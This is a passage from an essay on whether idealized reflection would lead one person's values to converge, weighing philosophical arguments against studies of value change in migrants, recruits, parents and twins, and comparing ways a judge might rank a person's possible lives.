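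Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility that a good experience makes its own value evident to whoever has it, which could still lead the runs to agree. If caring for a child were like that, one might expect all 100 mothers to have noticed its value, yet 35 of them rank family below both craft and public service. Perhaps they noticed and still found the other two more valuable. Even if all the runs did agree, that would not settle whether they had found the truth. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an antirealist could both believe that all humans would converge and still dispute whether the result was true.

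### Whether it is enough that the branches reject the same things

Another reply accepts the divergence but denies that it matters much, because some answers can be clear even when others aren't. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men are plainly bald. Carlsmith is quite sympathetic to this reply. He doubts that any plausible idealized Joe would devote himself to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for the actual Joe to do that. The actual Joe might also be right to prefer any of these idealized selves' worlds to the one he would make without further thought.

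So status is a mistake for Ana even if nothing settles the order of the other three. The rule of acting only on agreement can still hold if Carlsmith's argument is right, because it doesn't require a complete ranking.

But Ana's case differs from baldness because she has to decide how to divide her life between family, craft and public service, which is exactly what the runs disagree about. We can usually leave borderline cases of baldness undecided, because nothing depends on them.

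Agreement about means, such as health and money, may also resolve fewer disagreements as people become better at getting what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare someone who thinks pleasure makes a life good with someone who thinks getting what you want does. For now, these two people favour mostly the same improvements. But if advanced technology perfected a life for pleasure, the result might be a featureless bliss with hardly any wants, and the second person would consider that a poor life.

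### Betting on convergence

Some people argue that, given this uncertainty, Ana should act as if her branches would converge, however unlikely that seems. Suppose she agrees to adopt whatever values the machine's procedure produces. If enough reflection would lead all her branches to the same values, she gains by adopting them. If it wouldn't, one result is as good as another, so she loses nothing.

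Gloor answers that this holds only for people with no firm convictions. He compares moral views to mountains. If fog keeps you from seeing whether there is one mountain or several, it makes sense to look further. If the fog lifts on several and none attracts you, you still have nothing to lose by looking further. But if you have already found the one you want to climb, you would have to give it up to start again. Learning that there are others need not change your mind, just as a marathon runner doesn't lose interest in long distances when she learns that sprinters are fit too.

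Gloor argues that convictions matter just as much if other careful thinkers would never come to share them, because either way they consist of features of a moral view that a person finds worth organising her life around. A loss of convictions in a world without convergence is therefore as real as a gain in a world with it. How far to bet on convergence depends on how likely it is and how much one already has to lose.

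We can estimate this roughly from Ana's scores at 30. Adopting a family Ana's values would lose her 3 points, and adopting a public-service Ana's would lose her 10. If there is no convergence and she adopts the values of a run drawn at random, she loses 3.7 points on average. Suppose convergence would gain her 10 points. She should then bet on it only if she thinks it more than about 27 per cent likely. If she gave all three lives the same score, she would lose nothing without convergence, so she could bet on it however unlikely she thought it was.

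*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses decision theory to give a formal guarantee that learning about one's own values is worthwhile, assuming it takes almost no thought or time. This result may not support the bet. It treats a person's present values as hypotheses that she can revise, but if Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact about whether some of Ana's hypotheses are true. And if reflection replaces a conviction she would rather have kept, that is a loss even if the simulation takes her no thought or time.

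Moorhouse and MacAskill make a different kind of bet, which doesn't assume that a person loses nothing if she bets wrongly. They think people should act mostly as if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge. If they wouldn't, the best way for a person to promote her own values might be to seek power, but even a hundredfold increase in her power might add only a millionth of the value the future would have if she controlled everything. If they would converge, they think she could do more good than that by helping humanity survive and flourish. The argument depends on this difference in how much one person can do for the whole future, and Ana's choice between a cradle and a lathe involves no such difference.

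A reader of Gloor's post asked how it could be safe to form convictions while we are still confused about basic matters such as consciousness. The reader's concern was that a persuasive argument might always turn up later, and the only protection would be to refuse to hear it. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that it leaves room for changes one would endorse. He would wait for more insight about consciousness. But he thinks people can reasonably decide now how much of their lives to devote to others, because the question is urgent and he doesn't expect new technology to make it much easier.

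He also points out that nobody can put off every conviction until after the reflection. Someone has to decide beforehand how long it will last, who will keep the person company and which AI will advise her. If she can make those decisions now, he sees no reason why she can't make others. People may even be better prepared for familiar moral questions than for designing experiments in virtual reality.

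This is a good argument for Ana's love of craft, which she has tested for years in her own workshop. It is weaker for her ranking of craft above family, because she has never had a child. Her confidence in that ranking may come from having experienced only one of the two closely.

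## Evidence on how far one person's values could diverge

Ana's split of 40, 35 and 25 is only an example, and real people's branches might differ much more or much less than hers. Researchers can't check this directly, because nobody lives the same life twice. They can only compare different people, or the same people at different times.

Comparing parents with people who have no children is a poor way to measure how parenthood changes a person's values, because the two groups often differ beforehand. PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals* describes research by Caroline Wehner and her team on women's life goals before and after a first birth. Before the birth, the future mothers were already less interested in status than the women who stayed childless. Someone who surveyed both groups only afterwards could have mistaken this difference for an effect of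 motherhood.

Mothers' disagreements about family mix earlier differences between the women with the effects of what happened to them, as with the soldiers who came out of a war kinder or harsher. We can use only those effects to estimate how much Ana's branches would disagree.

### Persons and branches

The law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. If Y is the score a person ends up with, then

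Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | person]) + E[Var(Y | person)].

The first term is how much people differ in their average score across all their branches. The second is how much each person's branches vary around her own average, averaged over everyone in the group.

Suppose many mothers score the importance of family from 0 to 10, and a quarter of them choose each of the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5. At least three different populations could have given these answers.

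| What the women's branches are like | Variance between persons | Variance between branches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each woman gives the same score in all her branches | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half the women end up at 6 or 8, the other half at 2 or 4, depending on luck | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Any woman could end up at 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the first population, a woman's later score could be predicted from a single simulation of her life. In the third, simulating her life would be no more informative about her than simulating her neighbour's. A survey that measures each woman only once, after her child is born, can't distinguish these populations.

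Surveying the same people before and after an event gives better evidence. The correlation between their earlier and later answers, r, is called the retest correlation. The earlier answers account for a share r² of the variance in the later ones. The remaining 1 − r² includes any variance due to branching, but also measurement error and differences between people that the first survey missed. For example, a woman may have been bound to find babies dull, though no question before the birth would have shown it. So 1 − r² is an upper limit on the share due to branching, and the true share could be much lower.

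Even this ceiling covers only events that happen to people individually, because everyone in a survey of one country in one decade lives through the same recession or war. Some of Ana's branches might go through a recession or war that others don't, and such a survey can't show how much further that would make her values diverge.

### Migrants, recruits and students

Much of the research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People score how important each value is to them, and researchers often subtract each person's average score to show which values that person places above others. The questionnaires measure general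 priorities, so they would not detect a change if a mother loved Mateo in one run and Inês in another.

Lönnqvist and colleagues gave such a questionnaire to 145 Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent living in Russia, before they moved to Finland and again about 19 months later. The University of Helsinki's *INPRES project* reports that, on average, universalism and security became more important to the migrants, and power and achievement less important. But any two migrants' patterns of change shared only 2 per cent of their variance, a correlation of about 0.14.

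The migrants were different people, so some of this variety would have appeared even if each had only one possible future. Careless or hesitant answers also make changes look less alike than they are, because a difference between two imprecise scores is usually less precise than either score. Still, the changes weren't just noise, because within one person related values tended to move together and conflicting ones in opposite directions, much as Schwartz's circle would predict. If branches follow the same pattern, Ana's values can't diverge in every direction. A run that made her much keener on power would probably also make her care less about the welfare of strangers.

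Other studies from the same project examined whether migrants' experiences in Finland affected their attitudes. In a one-year follow-up of 141 people, those who had pleasant contact with Finns thought better of them, and those who felt discriminated against thought worse of them and felt less Finnish. Among 136 migrants surveyed three times, however, changes in perceived discrimination were not associated with changes in support for multiculturalism. So the landlady in Toronto might change the emigrant's opinion of Canadians but not the emigrant's wider outlook. Even the effect on the emigrant's opinion of Canadians is uncertain, because people who already dislike their hosts may notice more slights.

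Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, followed four groups in Britain. They mainly found that people choose lives that already suit them. Police recruits in their second week of training, before they had worked alongside experienced officers, valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other British people their age. Eight to eleven months before their courses began, applicants who were fairly sure they would study psychology cared more about other people's welfare, and less about power, than future business students did.

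This tendency should keep a person's branches somewhat similar. If Ana's values at 30 lead her back to the workshop in most of her runs, most of the later Anas will have learned from working there.

The groups also differed in how well people's first answers predicted their later ones.

| Group | Time between first and last survey | Values whose average changed | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
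| 39 police trainees | 9 months | none | 0.12 to 0.82, average 0.60 |
| 131 psychology students | 2 years | 4 of 10 | 0.34 to 0.58, average 0.47 |
| 65 business students | 2 years | none | 0.40 to 0.63, average 0.52 |
| 151 Polish migrants | 18 months | 2 of 10 | 0.50 to 0.69, average 0.61 |

Bardi and colleagues expected migration to change people most, since it changes their work, home, friends and language at once. The migrants' average values did move towards those of British people, and the overall gap roughly halved. Yet the migrants kept their positions relative to one another better than the students did. This suggests that an experience can change most people's values in the same direction without making them diverge, so a large average change is not evidence of large divergence. The comparison with the students is rough, because the migrants were older and filled in a different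 questionnaire.

### Averages that hide opposite changes

A stable average can also hide considerable change in individuals. The police trainees' average score for security rose slightly, from 0.58 to 0.75, which could easily have been chance. But the retest correlation was only 0.12, so their initial scores barely predicted their scores nine months later. The published figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 57 per cent of the trainees came to value security more and 43 per cent less.

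Bardi and colleagues think police work could have this effect because officers protect public safety while risking their own. A trainee whose first arrest goes smoothly and one whose first arrest ends in a fight may draw different lessons. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the lowest of ten correlations in a sample of 39, and chance probably exaggerated how low that correlation was.

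The trainees' scores for power probably aren't as clear a case as they look, because measurement error could account for all the apparent movement. The average was −1.77 at both surveys, while individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. But the score rested on only two questions, and answers to them agreed so loosely that its estimated reliability was 0.47. With that reliability, scores from the two surveys would correlate at only about 0.47 even if nobody had changed. The actual correlation was slightly higher, at 0.53.

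Measurement error matters for better questionnaires too. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and a retest correlation of 0.6. The first answers then leave 64 per cent of the variance in the later answers unexplained. Dividing 0.6 by 0.7 corrects for the error and gives a correlation of about 0.86, which leaves only about 27 per cent of the variance in people's true scores unexplained. Much of the apparent divergence in these studies may therefore be measurement error.

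In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) surveyed 187 Italians in July 2020, when the virus was in retreat, and again in November, at the height of the second wave. He grouped Schwartz's values into four families and used a statistical model that separates change from measurement error. None of the four averages changed, but individuals differed significantly in how much they changed on all four. People whose finances had worsened during the pandemic were more likely to have moved towards *conservation* (security, conformity and tradition) than people whose finances had stayed the same.

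Vecchione's result is stronger evidence of hidden change than the trainees' scores because it doesn't depend on treating every inconsistent answer as a change in values. People whose conservation scores had risen also reported behaving more cautiously or obediently than their earlier scores would have predicted. However, losing income in the pandemic was only partly luck. A waiter and a civil servant faced different risks from the start, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how they responded.

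The psychology students are a similar example over a longer time. Their average score for benevolence was 0.89 in the first year and 0.90 in the third. But those who were considering a lucrative career by the third year tended to value benevolence less than before, and those considering management tended to value power more. Bardi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the plans had changed the values or the reverse, though presumably each can encourage the other.

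The students' figures allow a rough comparison with Ana if benevolence stands in for family and achievement for career. In the third year, the average student scored benevolence at 0.90 and achievement at 0.43. Consider a student who began at the average on both. Suppose that chance events over the next two years caused all the variance in her later scores that her first answers don't explain, and that the two scores followed independent bell curves. Then about 31 per cent of her branches would put achievement above benevolence. If half the unexplained variance were error, about 25 per cent would. Craft ranks above family in 35 of Ana's 100 runs. That divergence is wider than the student's, but not absurd, since Ana has twenty years to change rather than two.

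The questionnaires could also miss some divergence. An Ana who devotes herself to family and cares for her parents might give the same answers about helping others as an Ana who devotes herself to public service and visits the sick, though they would spend their lives quite differently.

### New parents

Average results for new parents differ from study to study, partly because the studies measure different things. A 2018 paper by Lönnqvist and colleagues, listed in Exaly's *Citation report*, examined men and women entering parenthood. Its main result for women, according to its title, is that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation. McHugh (2016), in *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers*, surveyed women during pregnancy and after the birth, and found that some values rose in importance while others fell. The women were already pregnant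 at the first survey, though, so their values may have begun to change before then. Averages like these show how a typical mother's values might change, but they don't show how much one mother's values would differ between simulated branches of her life.

The strongest evidence that branches might stay close comes from *Stability and change of spirituality following childbirth* (Trutzenberg and Eid, 2026), which studied 138 people in Switzerland who had their first child between two surveys three years apart. To separate the effect of the birth from existing differences, Trutzenberg and Eid matched these parents with childless people, and with parents who were having another child, on characteristics recorded before the births. They used six different sets of characteristics, producing 23 matched samples. The new parents' average spirituality didn't change, and it didn't develop differently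 from the comparison group's in any sample.

Individuals changed little as well. The retest correlation was 0.87 for mothers and 0.92 for fathers, and at least 0.95 after correction for measurement error. With that error removed, spirituality before the birth therefore accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance in spirituality three years later. Differences in parents' luck, such as a long labour or a sleepless baby, can explain at most the remaining tenth, which also includes the effects of differences between people that the surveys missed. Mothers were not clearly less predictable than childless women, whose correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 across the matched samples.

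One small sign of divergence is that the standard deviation of the mothers' scores grew from 3.7 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale, while the fathers' hardly changed. Trutzenberg and Eid think this may be because childbirth made some women lastingly more spiritual and others less so, though the high correlations suggest that such changes were limited. Knowing what sort of births these women had would help, but the study wasn't designed to find out.

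A steady spread in a group does not rule out divergence, because a group starts out varied, while one person's branches all start from the same point. If half the high scorers swapped scores with low scorers, the group's spread wouldn't change, though many of its members would have changed a great deal. So the correlations are better evidence of stability than the fathers' steady spread.

It is unclear how far the Swiss result applies to Ana. Spirituality may be more settled at 30 than the relative priority of family and work, which a baby disrupts daily. Three years is also a short time. Before their first child, partners were very similar in spirituality, with the couple a person belonged to accounting for 76 per cent of the variance. This may be because people choose partners who resemble them. But if partners make each other alike, Ana might have turned out differently had she met someone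 else at 28, and following her through one marriage would not show this.

### Serious illness

People often report that serious illness changed what they care about. *Life gives you a lemon, you make lemonade* reports interviews with young men who had survived cancer. One of them, Michael, says he used to measure life by possessions and career and now measures it by "fine moments". The review *Existential Insights in Cancer* cites evidence that cancer patients care more about benevolence than other people do, and less about power and achievement. In *Emerging priorities and concerns in the wake of the COVID-19 pandemic*, about three quarters of 1,197 Americans, some of them chronically ill, reported in 2023 that the pandemic had changed their values or priorities, often towards family and friends.

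These reports are hard to weigh. The survivors and the Americans described their earlier values from memory, and someone who feels that an illness must have taught him something may remember himself as shallower than he was. Comparing patients with other people has the same weakness as comparing mothers with childless women. Vecchione, who had asked people about their values before the second wave, found no average change, though he followed them for only about 100 days and most of them presumably weren't ill.

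If the reports are accurate, illness may push many people in a similar direction. The branches in which Ana fell ill would then be more like one another than like the rest, and most of the divergence would come from whether she fell ill, not from how the illness went.

### Chance events as lotteries

The sex of a first child is close to random, so parents of girls and parents of boys don't differ much as groups before the birth. If their values differ afterwards, the child's sex is probably the cause. In effect, each group shows how the other's lives might have gone. Petit (2021), in *Individuals' values over the lifecycle*, made this comparison in two British studies that measured people's attitudes at several ages. He found that parents whose first child was a girl scored higher on conservation than those whose first child was a boy.

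He found the same for people who had ever had cancer, which he also treats as a chance event. This is less convincing because smoking, for example, affects the risk of cancer and varies between social groups with different values. People who had been unemployed were also more attached to conservation, and much more concerned for others, but Petit acknowledges that unemployment is harder to analyse.

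A lottery like this gives a minimum for the average variance between a parent's branches. Suppose a girl and a boy are equally likely, and having a girl instead of a boy raises a parent's score by δ. The parent's branches then lie δ/2 above or below the midpoint, so this one event gives a variance of δ²/4. If δ differs between parents, the average variance from this event is at least d²/4, where d is the average δ, measured as the difference in average score between parents of girls and parents of boys.

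A child's sex could affect each parent's values even if parents of daughters and parents of sons had the same average score. If having a daughter rather than a son raised half the parents' scores by one point and lowered the other half's by one point, the two groups' averages would be equal, but each parent's branches would have a variance of 0.25. To detect this, researchers would need to know beforehand which parents' scores were likely to rise and which were likely to fall.

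People often seem to differ in how they respond to life events. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, surveyed 623 people three times at two-year intervals, and also asked people who knew them. The effects of life events depended on a person's age and gender and on how she perceived the event. The study covered personality traits, not values, but it suggests another way for branches to separate. Ana might see a premature birth as a disaster in one run and as a narrow escape in another, perhaps because of what a nurse said to her that night.

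### How a small difference could grow

Petit also has a model of how values change, which shows how a small accident could have a large effect on one person and almost none on another. People in the model want their values to stay close to what they were and to those of the group they identify with, so each period a person's new value is a weighted average of her previous value and the group's average. She can change groups, and joins the one whose average is nearer to her own value.

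Suppose one group averages −1 and another +1, and that in each period a person moves halfway toward the average of the nearer group. Ana starts at −0.1. In one run, she moves toward the lower group, to −0.55 and then to about −0.78. In another run, a small event first raises her to 0.1, so she moves toward the upper group instead, to 0.55 and then to about 0.78. The two versions of Ana were 0.2 apart after the event. Two periods later they are 1.55 apart, and the gap is still growing.

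If she had started at −0.6, the same event would have raised her only to −0.4. Both Anas would then be in the lower group, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05.

Petit's data don't test this prediction directly, but they do support his assumption that values are linked. Events that raised conservation also lowered people's concern for others by about a third as much. The model is still a useful warning about averages, because the second term in the law of total variance is an average over everyone. It could be modest even if a few people, perhaps including a woman torn between two circles of friends, could each end up with very different values depending on chance.

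Age may also matter. *Aggression and personal values in immigrant adolescents* (2026) followed young immigrants through four surveys and found that their values changed, but that values already important to them changed less. This may be because values settle as they become part of a young person's identity. If so, simulations that start when Ana is 14 would vary more than simulations that start when she is 30.

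### Twins, cloned animals and parallel groups

Identical twins are the closest natural equivalent to running the same person's life twice. They have nearly the same genes and usually the same parents, so neither alone can explain why their values differ. Twin researchers divide the variance in a trait into a part due to genes, a part due to whatever else makes children in one family alike, and a *non-shared* part, which is everything that makes identical twins raised together differ.

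The non-shared part includes measurement error, so it does not equal the variance between branches. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.5 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, the non-shared part is 50 per cent of the variance. Of those 50 points, 30 are error and 20 reflect real differences between the twins.

Twins' lives also diverge much earlier than Ana's runs do. One twin may have been ill as a baby or had a kinder teacher at seven, while all 100 Anas share the same life up to age 30. This should make twins differ more than the runs would. But twins grow up in the same country and decade, and they can talk to each other. They may copy each other or try hard to be different, which Ana cannot do with her counterparts in other runs.

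A scientist could run a stricter test by keeping genetically identical animals in one enclosure, with the same food and space, and watching whether they still came to behave differently. If they did, neither genes nor an obvious difference in surroundings could explain it. But the result would concern habits such as how far an animal roams, and it would take many more steps of argument to draw a conclusion about how a person ranks family and craft.

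Studies of twins and animals don't capture how whole communities can diverge. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to groups that start with the same questions and can't see other groups' answers. Within each group, people see earlier members' opinions before giving their own. If the groups end up with different majorities, the order in which people happened to speak probably influenced the result. Such an experiment would show how a circle of friends might settle on one view or its opposite, though opinions given in an afternoon are much easier to change than values built up over twenty years.

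### Simulated people

A researcher can describe a person to a language model, have it play her through a series of conversations, and repeat the process many times. But it is hard to know whether the variation between runs resembles that of a real person.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether simulated people hold the values they are supposed to hold. They gave three language models profiles of about 1,200 real participants in the World Values Survey. Each profile included the participant's age, country, religion and work, and a summary of their values. The simulated people then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age with partners from other cultures. After each conversation, the model recorded what had happened and how it might have affected the simulated person's values, and used this record in later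 conversations.

From the start, more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values. Only 2 to 7 per cent drifted substantially afterwards. The resulting values were also distributed differently from those in the survey. Many moderate people came out as more traditional and more concerned with survival than they should have been, and some rare combinations of values became much too common.

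These runs simulated many different people, so they don't show how much repeated runs of one person would vary. They do show that the starting point can be wrong. If a model's version of Ana isn't like Ana in the first conversation, a hundred runs will show how somebody else might have developed. The low rate of drift isn't reassuring either, because a model might keep a person steady by repeating itself. One of the three models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and stronger models may be more faithful.

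How much a language model's output varies from run to run also depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Raising it might make Ana's 100 lives more varied without making any of them more realistic. Whoever chose the setting would need evidence about real people to know how much variety was right.

### What would measure it better

Researchers could improve this evidence in some straightforward ways. They could survey people several times before an event as well as after it, to separate temporary fluctuations from lasting change. They could also record more about each person beforehand, so that they mistake fewer existing differences for the effects of chance.

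Studying more lotteries would also help. Some countries allocate visas at random among applicants, so researchers can study how moving abroad changes people compared with staying at home. Some universities assign roommates at random, which is closer to the case of the emigrant and her landlady because everyone has made the same move and only the company differs. If researchers followed such people for twenty years, they could learn how much a chance acquaintance matters and whether the effect grows or fades.

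Although each person has only one life, a simulation could be tested against the lives of many people. Suppose a machine simulated 100 futures for each of 10,000 women aged 30, and researchers waited to see what the women came to value. If the machine's probabilities were accurate, about 35 per cent of the outcomes it had given a 35 per cent chance should have happened. The simulated futures would be too similar if the women often ended up outside their range, and too varied if the women nearly always ended up in the middle of it.

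In the example with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, a machine could pass this test by giving every woman a 25 per cent chance of each score. Its forecasts would come true at the right rate in all three populations, including the one where luck makes no difference. So among the machines that pass, researchers should prefer the one that makes the narrowest forecasts. If that machine could predict from a woman's life so far that she would end up at 6 or 8, then some of the spread in the first machine's forecasts came from differences between women rather than from luck. The spread remaining in the best machine's forecasts would be a new upper limit on the variance between branches, and a better machine might lower it again.

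## Whether any standpoint can compare the branches

If Ana's branches diverge, it would help to have a judge who could compare them all and say which life went best. The Anas themselves are poor candidates, because each judges by values she formed in her own life. A craft Ana may think the family Anas wasted a talent, and a family Ana may think the craft Anas missed their children's best years. They could agree on every fact about both lives and still disagree about which was better.

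Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, describes a woman, Jackie, whose verdict on a life may change when she finds that the life is hers. Jackie thinks she has a happy marriage, but her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly this position and calls that woman's life pitiable. That afternoon she learns the truth about her own marriage. She may now decide that her life is worse than she thought but far from pitiable, because she has friends, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell thinks it isn't easy to say whether her first verdict was impartial or just cold, or whether her later one shows more sensitivity or only self-protection.

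Ana at 30 is like Jackie in the cinema, and the older Anas are like Jackie at home. A better judge might be someone who knew every life from the inside and didn't belong to any of them.

### Living every life and forgetting it

Sobel considered a single judge who has lived all the lives. She can't simply live them one after another. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his example of a first kiss. A person could have had many different first kisses, but after one she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Ana can't have a first child twice either. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. A judge who remembered the news from an earlier life would not be shocked by it in the next, so she wouldn't learn what that life was like for the person living it.

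The judge therefore has to forget. For Ana, the amnesia model would work like this:

1. A copy of Ana lives one complete life, perhaps as a mother who puts family first, without knowing that she is a judge.
2. The machine removes her memory of that life.
3. She lives another life from the same starting point and forgets it too, and so on until she has lived them all.
4. The machine gives back all her memories, and she compares the lives.

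Campbell likens this to dreaming. A dreamer takes each dream for real life, then wakes, remembers it and knows it was a dream. In this model, one life also doesn't affect the next, because each begins with the same Ana.

crazy88 and Muehlhauser set out two objections that Sobel made to the model. The first is that remembering a life from a changed outlook is very different from living it. A craft Ana was proud of her first violin. The judge remembers that pride, but she also remembers 65 lives in which she put something else first, and the violin may now strike her as a small thing. The model made her live the life because nobody could evaluate it from outside, yet when she finally evaluates it, she is outside it again.

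Sobel also thought the process might drive the judge insane. A designer could require a judge who stays sane, but perhaps any judge similar enough to Ana to speak for her would break down. A mind that could calmly regain the memories of a hundred lives might be too unlike hers for its preferences to be much evidence of what is good for her.

The machine could reduce the strain by returning only two lives at a time. Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with two points for a win, one for a near tie and none for a loss. The points give a sensible order even when a judge can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X was better than Z. X gets three points, Y two and Z one. A hundred lives make 4,950 pairs, and the judge could relive either life in a pair whenever her memory seemed unreliable.

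Campbell admits that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at once. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at once either, and people compare them. This is a good answer if the judge only has to say which life felt better, but less convincing if she has to say whether family matters more than craft, since that depends on what she cares about when she wakes up.

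### Copies who never meet

A machine that runs separate copies of Ana doesn't need to make anyone forget. Each copy starts at 30 and lives one life, so no earlier life spoils her experience, and no copy has to keep a hundred lives in mind. crazy88 and Muehlhauser's parliament avoids the amnesia objections this way.

However, each copy, like each of the parliament's delegates, has lived only one of the lives. She can only describe it to the others, who will understand it about as well as people usually understand a friend's account of something they have never done themselves.

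The designers could give a craft Ana the memories of a family Ana at the end of her run. This brings back the problem of remembering a life from a changed outlook, but now the designers can measure it. They could also give the craft Ana's memories to the family Ana. Both women would then remember both lives, and would differ only in which one they had lived themselves. If both preferred the same life, the preference probably wouldn't come from that difference. If each still preferred her own, sharing memories wouldn't have been enough to make them impartial.

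### Why Ana should listen to such a judge

Even a judge who managed to absorb every life might have no authority over Ana. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued this in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed.

Rosati held that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed adviser may care about other things. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel for her friends to grasp how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman lacks that sympathy, the adviser's wish may not move her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

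Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is simple because neither flavour changes the tastes of the person who eats it. But appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of determined obtuseness. An adviser who fully appreciated both would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no character of her own to prefer either with. Ana's judge would have this problem. If she feels the full attraction of both the workshop and family life, she needs further priorities to choose between them, and nobody has said where she should get them.

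Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument affects only theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, but it would not give us someone who could compare Ana's branches, because Ana may be incapable of knowing two of these lives from the inside.

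Beaulieu (1997) answers a related complaint. Rosati said that full-information theories can't properly address what kind of person someone should be, because they identify her with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ana at 30 wants to become more patient, an adviser who has learned patience is telling her about something she already cares about. The adviser therefore has some authority, but that authority comes from Ana's present values.

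### Defining her good and finding out about it

How much these objections matter depends on what the judge is for. Sobel discusses the philosopher David Enoch's argument about a watch. You put a new battery in a watch so that it will show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a dying battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Enoch concludes that people who define a person's good by the wishes of an improved self have no reason to improve that self, unless they secretly believe there is a right answer for her to find.

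Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what each option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours and vary their order so that she tastes each one properly. She can do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. A wish based on a false picture of a life is, in a sense, not a wish for that life. Sobel accepts, though, that the definition would be damaged if nobody could have an accurate forecast of all the lives open to her.

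It would be less of a problem for a method of gathering evidence. A hospital can compare two treatments even when no patient has had both, because it can measure the same things in every patient, such as pain and survival. A machine could similarly compare Ana's copies without a judge who had lived all their lives.

But the hospital's staff know what they are trying to improve. In a comment under the post by crazy88 and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a programmer to make a chess program play "good moves". The programmer can't use this advice. If she knows that a good move is one that leads to a won position, and can test for one, she can begin to approximate good moves, even though no computer she owns could find the perfect move. An approximation is also acceptable for Ana's machine, but its designers still have to say what they are approximating. One simple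 suggestion is to ask whether Ana would be glad of her choice.

### Choices that confirm or defeat themselves

Ana became a parent in all 100 of her runs. Suppose the machine runs her another 100 times without a child, then asks every Ana whether she is glad or sorry about how that choice turned out. If nearly all the Anas within each group agree, there are four possible results.

| | Anas without a child are glad | Anas without a child are sorry |
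|---|---|---|
| **Anas with a child are glad** | Each choice confirms itself, so the answers leave the choice open | Both groups favour having a child |
| **Anas with a child are sorry** | Both groups favour not having one | Each choice defeats itself, which is muddle |

When both groups are glad, each is recommending its own life. Ana will approve of her choice whichever option she picks, so her future approval can't help her decide.

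When both groups are sorry, Ana's wishes are muddled, like those of the person in Yudkowsky's example who doesn't want the banana if he gets it and complains if he doesn't. The machine can predict that she will be sorry either way. Spread is different, because if half the mothers were glad and half were sorry, nobody could predict how a particular Ana would feel. Yudkowsky makes opposition count for less when it is muddled, so the mothers' regret should count for less against having a child if the childless Anas also regret their choice.

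Ana could get into further trouble if she tried to satisfy the values she expected to have. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories about what a person ought to do given her beliefs. On such theories, a hungry guest who has no idea that the canapés are poisoned ought to eat them. Some of these theories imply *Decision Dependence*, Hare and Hedden's term for the claim that what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do.

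For example, suppose that with a child Ana would score having one at 8 and not having one at 5, and that without a child she would score them at 4 and 7. Either way, she would be glad of the outcome. Let *p* be her current estimate of the probability that she will have a child. If she weights each set of scores by how likely she is to hold it, having a child is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and not having one is worth 5*p* + 7(1 − *p*). Having a child scores higher whenever *p* is more than a half. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely, the scores are 6.4 and 5.8, so she has a reason to go ahead, which makes a child more likely still. If she starts at 40 per cent, the scores are 5.6 and 6.2, and the same reasoning leads her not to have one, so her initial estimate of what she will do ends up determining what she does.

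Now suppose she would regret either choice. If she had a child, she would score having one at 5 and not having one at 8. If she didn't, she would score them at 7 and 4. When her probability of having a child is 60 per cent, having one averages 5.8 and not having one averages 6.4, so she turns against it. At 40 per cent, the averages are 6.2 and 5.6, so she turns back. Whenever she leans towards one choice, the other looks better, which pushes her towards a probability of a half, where both average 6.

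She could avoid this by not treating her forecast of her own behaviour as a reason. She would then need another way to choose, such as comparing how bad the two regrets would be. If the mothers miss their sleep and the childless Anas grieve for years, the choice is easy. The machine could also look for a third option. If the mothers regret giving up the workshop and the childless Anas regret having no children around them, a smaller workshop with a nursery next door might suit them both.

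### Loving a child and having been right to have one

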